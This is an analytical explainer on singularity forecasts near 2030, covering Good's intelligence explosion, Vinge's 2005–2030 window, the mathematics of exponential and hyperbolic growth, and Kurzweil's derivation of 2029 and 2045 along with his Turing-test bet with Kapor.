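# Forecasts of an AI Singularity around 2030 and Their Critics

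## What does a forecast of a singularity around 2030 claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Since the early 1990s, writers, inventors, modellers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have predicted dates for it or for events that might lead to it, and many of those dates fall near 2030. Critics respond that the trends behind these forecasts will level off, that the machines in question are much further away, or that nobody can date such a thing at all. They disagree partly because people use the word differently. Two people who both expect "the singularity by 2030" may expect different events, so one forecast could prove right and the other wrong.

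In 2026, the word "singularity" was used in at least three senses. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the word as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, gave a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, mainly meant that science as a whole would speed up. Reuters, in an account of the lecture carried in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), explained the singularity as AI development outpacing human control.

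### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the mathematicians behind the electronic computer, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but Ulam does not say whether von Neumann had this technical sense in mind. Ulam recounts the remark in one sentence, without giving a date for the singularity or mentioning thinking machines.

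Alan Turing supposed in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good later argued for this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would need to invent only the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

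Good's premises imply a better machine, but an intelligence explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easier to find, or at least not so much harder that the gains dwindle. Good did not argue for this further premise at length, and much of the later dispute concerns it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". He had already used the term in a 1983 magazine piece, where he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His best-remembered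 definition came later, in the San Francisco talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where Vinge (2007) said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In the 1993 essay, he also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. Vinge's own forecast was looser. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

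The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated exponential trends in computing to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he repeated both predictions in a 2024 sequel. Newspapers fairly often confuse the two dates.

### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noticed early on that people no longer meant the same thing by "singularity". Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. A glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, attributes these to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively.

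The acceleration claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so change is faster today than it was five hundred years ago, and was faster then than five thousand years ago. The strong version adds that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which can therefore be used to predict the future. The horizon claim is that once minds greater than ours are shaping events, nobody with a human mind can say what happens next. Good's claim is that AI improves the AI that does the improving, which creates a feedback loop.

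Any one of these could hold while the other two fail. An example for acceleration is *Singularity, part 2*, a post by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank. It treated the "Singularity" as the second half of the information technology revolution, in which economic growth would climb from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100%, over roughly a decade, in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. A statistician could still plot an economy that doubled every year, however bewildering it was to live in, and nothing in those figures requires a machine that designs its own successor.

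Suppose that researchers reach superhuman intelligence by slow, even steps, and that the resulting machine cannot improve itself, perhaps because its hardware is already as good as physics allows. Progress would not accelerate, but humans might still be unable to understand the machine's plans. *Models of singularity* (2011), an extended abstract that catalogues the mathematical models, includes such a case under the name "linear singularity", which need not involve any acceleration. It also lists a logistic version, in which growth slows by itself and "singularity" refers to the inflexion point, the historically brief passage from a world with hardly any technology to one with all the technology it will ever have.

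A self-improvement loop can also run without causing an explosion. If an AI system makes itself 10% better, then 5%, then 2.5%, with each gain half the last, it never stops improving but ends up only about 21% better than it began. Whether real AI research behaves like this is an empirical question.

In their strong forms, acceleration and the horizon conflict. Anyone who extends a smooth curve to 2045 assumes that it stays predictable after machines have begun to outthink people, which Vinge denied. A speaker can easily slide between the two ideas, as Clark did in his lecture. He quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but according to Report, he also told the assembled finance officials that one of Anthropic's internal models had forecast, under certain conditions, US output of $44 trillion by 2030, against just over $30 trillion now. That is growth of roughly 10% a year, which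 would be extraordinary for a rich country. Nobody can forecast gross domestic product beyond Vinge's horizon, so Clark was defending acceleration in that passage.

### Which event has the date?

Four terms recur in these forecasts. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, which might take it from human level to superintelligence. The singularity is the drastic change in the world that might result.

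Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend separate claims about whether people will create human-level AI before 2100 and whether vastly superhuman AI would follow if they did. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might put the probability of human-level AI by 2030 at 50%, and the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence within a year of its arrival at 30%. The probability of both is then 15%. The probability of a singularity is lower still, because it also requires firms, governments and laboratories to change at something like the speed of the machines.

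Forecasters also disagree widely about how long the singularity would take to follow human-level AI. Good left no interval, since his machine starts out beyond the human level. Vinge wrote that we would be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the precipitating event. Kurzweil allows sixteen years. Someone who accepts human-level AI in 2029 could therefore consistently expect the singularity in 2029, in 2045 or never. The speed of the explosion may also depend on what AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop that improves only software from loops that also need better chip designs or more chip factories. The main delay in the software loop is the time it takes to train a new model, which is far shorter than the time it takes to build a factory.

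Superhuman intelligence could also arrive before anyone builds a human-level machine. Vinge listed three routes to it besides AI in the ordinary sense: large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very intimate interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A forecast of "the AI singularity" is therefore narrower than what Vinge had in mind when he named 2030.

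### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, for instance because it goes to infinity. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, though people often think it does.

Let x be some quantity that grows, such as population, output or the capability of AI systems. If x grows at a constant percentage rate a, then

dx/dt = ax,

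and the solution is x = x₀e^(at), where x₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth. Choose any date, however distant, and x is finite on that date. No year stands out either, because the curve looks the same from everywhere along it: one doubling always takes as long as the last.

Hyperbolic growth results when the percentage rate itself rises with x:

dx/dt = ax^(1+b), with b greater than 0.

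Dividing both sides by x shows the percentage rate to be ax^b, which goes up as x goes up. One can picture more people having more ideas, which feed more people. Separating the variables and integrating gives x = (x₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b). The bracket shrinks as time passes, and when it hits zero, x is infinite. That happens at

t∗ = x₀^(−b)/(ab).

An example shows how much b matters. Let a = 0.02, so that growth starts at 2% a year, and let x₀ = 1. With b = 0, growth is exponential, and x reaches e, or about 2.7, after 50 years. With b = 1, the solution is the hyperbola x = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The two curves stay fairly close for the first 25 years, at the end of which the exponential is at 1.6 and the hyperbola at 2. But each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The hyperbola reaches 50 at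 year 49 and is undefined at year 50.

Any b above zero eventually produces an infinity. This fits the findings of Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who surveyed such models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. But lowering b to 0.1 in the example moves the infinity from year 50 to year 500, so a forecaster who reads a date off a hyperbola relies heavily on an exponent estimated from rough data.

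Popular accounts leave out a family of curves between the exponential and the hyperbola, which grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. (An example is dx/dt = ax ln x with x₀ above 1, under which the logarithm of x grows exponentially.) The philosopher Toby Ord discusses these curves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought. He traces the difference to the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If building the next AI system always takes at least a month, at most twelve generations fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements make a finite improvement. Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Generations of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years, but the sum of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit, so the infinite point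 never arrives.

Close to t∗, the equation requires x to double in a day, then in a second, then in less time than light takes to cross a computer chip. But pregnancy takes nine months, and factories take years to build. Something that the equation leaves out has to take hold before t∗, so t∗ is best understood as the date by which the equation must have stopped being true. Physicists treat their own singularities in much the same way. The newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?* says that the equations for curved spacetime "no longer make sense" there, and compares this to dividing by zero.

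In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to historical estimates of world population and found that it went to infinity in November 2026. The trend broke down decades before that date. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) pointed to United Nations projections in which falling fertility was already breaking the hyperbolic pattern. Nothing in von Foerster's equation indicated that fertility would fall. We can use such a formula to work out a date by which it must fail, but not to predict whether a plateau, a collapse or some new kind of growth will follow.

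In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, the novelist and futurist Ramez Naam argues that people should drop the word "singularity". "The graph wouldn't suddenly go to infinity", he says, because being twice as smart as a human does not let a machine make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replies that no one claims it would. He worries about a climb to some very high value fairly quickly, though he too would be glad to retire the term. Dvorsky is right about the substance. In the worked example, x has already grown fifty-fold by the last year before t∗, so if the equation holds even until then, its later failure would not remove the concern. The impossibility of infinite growth therefore rules out one way of arriving at a date, but it does not refute a forecast of very fast growth.

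### The dates side by side

Only one forecast in the table below gives a date for the singularity by name, and that date is 2045. Vinge comes nearest to 2030, but he was predicting when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, and he gave a 25-year range ending in 2030. Von Foerster's curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense and is unrelated to AI. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent.

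| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before 2001 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | Fitted curve of world population reaches infinity | November 2026 |
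| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Superintelligence, after AI takes over AI research | Late 2027, in the scenario |

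## Why did Vernor Vinge expect superhuman intelligence by 2030?

In his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge argued that computer hardware had improved at an "amazingly steady" rate for decades, and that if this continued, people would create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He argued separately that such an intelligence would speed up progress beyond anything people could follow, and one could accept this argument but still reject his date.

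### From faster computers to superhuman minds

Vinge described AI, networks, interfaces and biology as four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing human intelligence. Having several routes also made him more confident, since any one of them would be enough.

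How much confidence the four routes should give depends on whether they can fail independently. If each has a 30% chance of success by 2030 and they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If they all depend on the same development, the probability can be as low as 30%. Vinge's routes seem closer to the dependent case because, by his own account, all of them except biology depend in large part on better hardware. *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of the essay, includes comments from 2003 in which he added that biology does too, indirectly.

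Vinge wrote that he based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend. A slightly revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits the word "largely". Vinge does not calculate in the essay how much computing a superhuman mind would need, but he reports a disagreement about the computing power of the human brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Some participants believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Others suspected that a single neuron computes far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

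Counting from 1992, Moravec's range runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. Vinge cites Moravec's book for the hardware trend but does not say that he got his window from Moravec's range. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common rule of thumb, it grows by a factor of a thousand in about 15 years and by a factor of ten billion in about 50. So even if the trend held steady, people who disagreed about how much computing a neuron does would expect hardware to match the brain in 2007 or in 2042.

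Human-level intelligence also requires the right software, not just hardware as powerful as a brain. Vinge thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-level machines before such hardware existed. He expected the software to need many false starts, so that the machines would arrive only once the hardware had gone well past that point. Because powerful hardware is necessary but not sufficient, the hardware trend gives some support to "not before 2005" but very little to "not after 2030". To support the later date, Vinge needed a limit on how long the software would take, and he did not offer one.

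The same gap appears in *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book on the singularity. Broderick attributes to "techno-optimists" the view that devices a hundred or a thousand times better than existing ones could mimic human complexity, and he concludes that we would get there between 2005 and 2030. If performance doubles every eighteen months, improvements of that size take only ten to fifteen years. Counted from Vinge's essay, that gives 2003 to 2008, so something other than hardware has to account for the remaining two decades before 2030.

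### Why progress would speed up

Vinge defended his prediction of runaway progress with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tried out in the world. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between us and other animals. It could also create even more intelligent successors, on a shorter time scale.

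Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a profoundly different kind. He asks whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would produce any human insight. An argument based on simulation speed supports only the weak kind, but Vinge believed the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

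The economist Robin Hanson disputed this step in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that there was presumably a threshold, and that the world might still have too little computing power to cross it. If Finney was right, decades of ordinary growth are not evidence for or against Vinge.

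### Thirty years, or 2005 to 2030?

In the essay's abstract, Vinge wrote that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. He repeated the thirty-year forecast in the body. The writer Charles Platt had told him privately that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so to avoid a "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030.

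A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be pushed back every year and never fail, whereas a fixed date can be checked. But Platt's remark also raises a question that Vinge did not address. If enthusiasts in 1963 wrongly expected thinking machines within thirty years, why trust the same expectation in 1993? Vinge could have replied that the computers of the 1960s were far too weak and that those of the 2020s would be much more powerful. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his forecast depend even more on hardware.

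The *Vernor Vinge* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online tally of AI predictions, covers only the thirty-year version and lists it as incorrect since 2023. This is too harsh, because Vinge offered the window as his more specific forecast.

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he gave no probability, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on his timing or defend it. People say they would be surprised by events with a probability of anything from 1% to perhaps 20%. If we assign 10% to an arrival before 2005 and 10% to one after 2030, 80% remains for the years between.

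That figure assumes that superhuman intelligence arrives at some point. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event occurred after 2030, which, read literally, does not cover the possibility that it never occurs. He took that possibility seriously. In the 1998 discussion, he ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them and put "no Singularity" second, behind a very sudden takeoff. If, for illustration, "never" gets 30% and the 80% applies only to the rest, the probability of an arrival in the window falls to 56%.

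The forecasts from these two readings differ more with each year that passes without the event. If the probability is spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, and 2026 ends with no superhuman intelligence, the reading that leaves 10% for everything after 2030, including never, gives about a 55% probability of arrival by the end of 2030. The reading that sets aside 30% for never gives about 19%. (Neither calculation accounts for what has happened in AI since 1993.) Vinge later chose the stronger wording when he said, in an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009), that he would "be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030", which covers "never" as well as "late". But in both 2007 and 2010, he called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, so a disaster such as a nuclear war in 2028 would not have proved him wrong.

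### What would count as failure?

Vinge's wording also makes it debatable what has to exist by the end of 2030. In 1993 he included people whose links to their computers were so intimate that one might "reasonably" consider them superhumanly intelligent. He also said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. The event had nearly happened by that loose standard when he wrote. Vinge (2010) was much stricter and required creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", so the forecast would fail if people still did better in a single field.

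It seems fairest to judge the forecast by the event to which Vinge attached the date, with the bar he set in 2010, rather than by its consequences. In 1993 he expected the world to change within days or months of the event, which nobody could overlook. But in the 2003 comments, he also allowed for a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades, perhaps more than a century. If someone claimed in 2031 that a soft takeoff had begun, it would be hard to show otherwise. Judged by the event, the forecast succeeds if a mind that clearly exceeds the best unaided people exists by 2030, even if the economy has hardly changed. It fails if there is no such mind by then, even if there is an economic boom.

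### The signs to expect beforehand

Vinge named several signs to look for before 2030. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, until only a small elite did productive work and true technological unemployment set in. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. Superhuman intelligence, however, would probably arrive without warning, perhaps even to the researchers responsible for it.

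Vinge sharpened these tests in his 1998 replies to critics. The unemployment had to persist, he wrote, and jobs moving to new sectors would not count. He would also watch how programmers built the largest systems. He would bet against the singularity if they kept to deterministic "software engineering", but thought it was probably on its way if they turned to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology. In that case, people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms in ten or fifteen years.

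The 1993 essay also describes a world in which the singularity never arrives. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. Vinge thought a shortfall of ten billion might mean "never" rather than 2042, because the trend would stall before making up the difference. Signal processing would be superb, but nothing would "wake up". He compared this to the golden age, and the end of progress, that Gunther Stent had foreseen in a 1969 book. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a passage that his fellow science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling later took up.

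### How Vinge reviewed his forecast

In 2003 Vinge still found the window reasonable, but he thought that his essay had missed the strongest argument against a singularity. We might have all the computing power we need and be unable to organise the parts. He had a half-joking formula for this, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) According to the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, is proportional to the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

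E = k log H.

If hardware grows exponentially, so that H = H₀e^(rt), then

E = k log H₀ + krt.

Software then improves by the same fixed amount, kr, every year, even though the hardware grows exponentially. Vinge did not claim that the formula was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". Under the formula, software would still eventually reach human level, because steady growth passes any fixed level, but this could take a very long time. Growth would accelerate only if better software also sped up the design of hardware. For example, if the growth rate of H were proportional to E, H would follow the equation dx/dt = ax ln x from the previous section. It would then grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

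Vinge (2005) told a conference of USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists, not to buy "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", although he had based the date in his 1993 essay on one. He recommended working out several scenarios instead, and based three of his four on possible futures of Moore's law. In one, the chips on which everything depends fail, and civilisation is in danger. In another, hardware stops improving and programmers live with old software for ever. In the third, hardware improves for long enough to produce our successors, which he still considered the most likely outcome short of disaster. The remaining scenario concerned ubiquitous law enforcement by computer.

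In his 2007 talk, Vinge explained how Moore's law could end without reaching any physical limit. He pointed to billion-dollar software projects, including some at the FBI and the US tax service, that did not run. If such failures continued, he reasoned, customers would stop paying for hardware that nobody could use, and manufacturers would slow down. Hardware progress therefore depends on useful software, and would not necessarily continue while programmers caught up. Vinge called this scenario the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

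Three years later, when friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge kept the same dates. As evidence, he noted that supercomputers had reached petaflops, or a thousand trillion operations a second, in line with Moravec's projection, and that computer models and statistical methods had come to dominate the sciences. The supercomputer speeds were evidence for the hardware trend, which was the least doubtful part of his argument. He was hopeful but brief about software, predicting that the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation would be "profoundly interesting". He died in March 2024, nearly seven years before the end of his forecast window.

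### Did more computing turn out to be the answer?

Vinge's defenders can point out that more computing later proved central to progress in AI, which is a good reply to critics who fairly object that a faster computer running a bad program only gives the wrong answer sooner. Neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on examples, often improve with more computing and more data, even if nobody has worked out how to organise their parts. The idea is decades old, but computers were long too slow for it. In 2005 Vinge suggested that the hardware might at last be "up to the promise" of such methods. In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics cards won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and ever larger training runs have since driven much of the progress in the field. The shift in method that Vinge had told people to watch for in 1998 therefore came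 at roughly the time he had suggested.

This answers the objection that hardware has little to do with intelligence, but it gives much weaker support for Vinge's date. AI companies obtained much of the extra computing power by spending far more money, which a trend in hardware performance does not predict. Equal steps of improvement have also tended to require multiplying the computing power each time, a pattern similar to Murphy's Counterpoint. A forecaster can't get a date from this pattern without knowing how many multiplications remain before machines surpass people. Participants in the 1992 workshop differed by a factor of ten million on the raw power of the brain alone. Vinge never settled on a figure, though Ray Kurzweil later tried to calculate one.

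## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when machines would match that figure and when they would far exceed it, which gave him 2045 for the singularity. To get 2029 for human-level AI, he also had to predict how soon neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain for engineers to copy its methods.

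### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's general claim is that technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the example of computer-aided design, which engineers use to design better computers. He also described a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful. He applied the law to the whole history of life, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Adding up a rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives nearer 15,000. One gets 20,000 by counting each decade at its closing rate.)

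General progress has no unit of measurement, so the best evidence for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes from computers. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The earliest were electromechanical calculators, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these five technologies. As each of the first four approached its limits, a new one took over before the overall trend could stall. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend.

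On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He explained this with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V:

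V = c₁W, dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose that spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), and that people gain knowledge in proportion to spending times V. Writing k for c₁c₂, we get dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The solution printed in the essay grows more slowly, because it has t² in the exponent, but the curve Kurzweil fitted to his data is a true double exponential. Like the other curves between the exponential and the hyperbola, it never reaches infinity. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, and that the singularity would look like a rupture only to people with minds as limited as ours.

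The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. Nothing in the model prevents discoveries from getting harder to make, which would slow growth. The case for the curve therefore depends on the record of computing prices.

Computing has since kept getting much cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022, cost about $1,600, or a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs around 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, and about 7 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that is good enough for many neural networks. The low-precision figure is the fairer comparison because Kurzweil had assumed neural-network calculations, and it is about thirty times lower than his forecast.

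### What he expects in 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. He treats a pass as evidence of human-level intelligence. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter by a critic, he has also repeatedly made the stronger claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The weaker forecast could come true without the stronger one, because a machine might fool judges in a typed conversation and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a roof.

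Kurzweil's singularity of 2045 is a merger of human and machine intelligence. He expected people to start extending their brains in the 2020s with nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells that would travel through the capillaries. The non-biological part of our thinking would predominate by the 2030s and be billions of times more capable than the biological part by the 2040s. He insisted that this would still be a human civilisation. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates but describes the singularity as adding millions of times the computing power that biology gave us. The two books do not measure quite the same thing, but it is odd that their figures for the same year differ so much.

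For the hardware part of his 2029 forecast, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy computing power equivalent to one human brain in the early 2020s. He called this "necessary but not sufficient" and thought even more critical was the software, which he expected engineers to get by reverse engineering the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of scans and models were growing at about the same pace, and that working models of brain regions followed closely behind the data. In the 2020s, nanobots would be able to scan the brain from inside, giving researchers what they needed to model all of it.

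AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never translates this fast growth into a number of years. Even if a scanner's resolution doubles annually, we still need to know what resolution is enough and how long people will take to turn the scans into a theory. He gives no calculation for 2029 comparable to the one for 2045. Nobody has yet scanned a living brain with nanobots, so if a machine passes the test by 2029, it will have been developed another way.

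### The calculation for 2045

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His 2005 book uses 10¹⁶. Multiplying that by a world population of about 10¹⁰ gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together.

He then compared this total with the computers that the world would make in a year. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world would be spending $10¹², or a trillion dollars, on computing each year. A trillion dollars is 10⁹ lots of $1,000, so the year's output would be

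10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶,

about the same as every human brain combined. Kurzweil said that this would not yet be the singularity, because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and the year's output would be

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵,

a billion times the human total. He set the date at 2045 because he considered this "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

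The AI Impacts reconstruction closely follows the book's passage on the date. It objects that Kurzweil does not explain why the transformation should come when the machines built each year equal a billion times all of humanity. Building machines equal to all of humanity every year sounds disruptive enough. The billion seems to follow from his choice of the moment when $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains, because $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000. Had he asked when $1 million would buy as much, the multiple would have been a million and the singularity would have come sooner.

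The date also depends on how fast computing improves between the two points. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. If "the early 2030s" means 2031, computing would have to double every five to six months for fourteen years. But the same book says computing power per dollar was doubling every year. The table shows when annual output would reach various multiples of the human total at each pace, if it equals that total in 2031 and spending stays at a trillion dollars.

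| Year's output compared with all human brains | At the pace the book requires | At one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 | 2031 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2041 |
| A million times | 2040 | 2051 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2061 |
| A trillion times | 2050 | 2071 |

On the curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001, the doubling time shrinks to about eight months by 2045, but $1,000 still does not buy 10²⁶ until about 2049. He may also have switched between two estimates. The book mentions that specialised chips and idle computers on the Internet could raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10²⁰. From there, he would need only twenty doublings of about eight months each, in line with the 2001 curve. But then the machines built in a single year of the early 2030s would already have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, and it would be even harder to explain why the singularity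 would not come until 2045.

Even a large error in the brain estimate changes Kurzweil's date by relatively little. The book gives a higher figure of 10¹⁹ for a simulation that copies the fine behaviour of every neuron. A thousandfold error amounts to ten doublings. If the brain does a thousand times more than Kurzweil thought, and we keep his multiple of a billion, the singularity moves from 2045 to about 2050 at the book's pace, or from 2061 to 2071 at one doubling a year. If it does a thousand times less, the date moves earlier by the same amount. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that errors of whole orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years", which is true as long as the growth continues. Showing that the brain is more complicated than he assumed therefore does little to weaken the forecast, unless critics can also show that the growth will stop or that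 computing power was the wrong thing to count.

AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares human brains with the computers made in one year, when he should compare them with all the computers in use. This smaller gap changes the date by a year at most, because when output doubles every year, all the computers ever made add up to at most twice the latest year's production.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

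In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing left many details of his test open, including how long the conversations should last and how expert the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets rules for most of these. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial takes 24 hours of conversation. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation. All four candidates may invent a life story. The human participants must have no implants or other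 help from machines.

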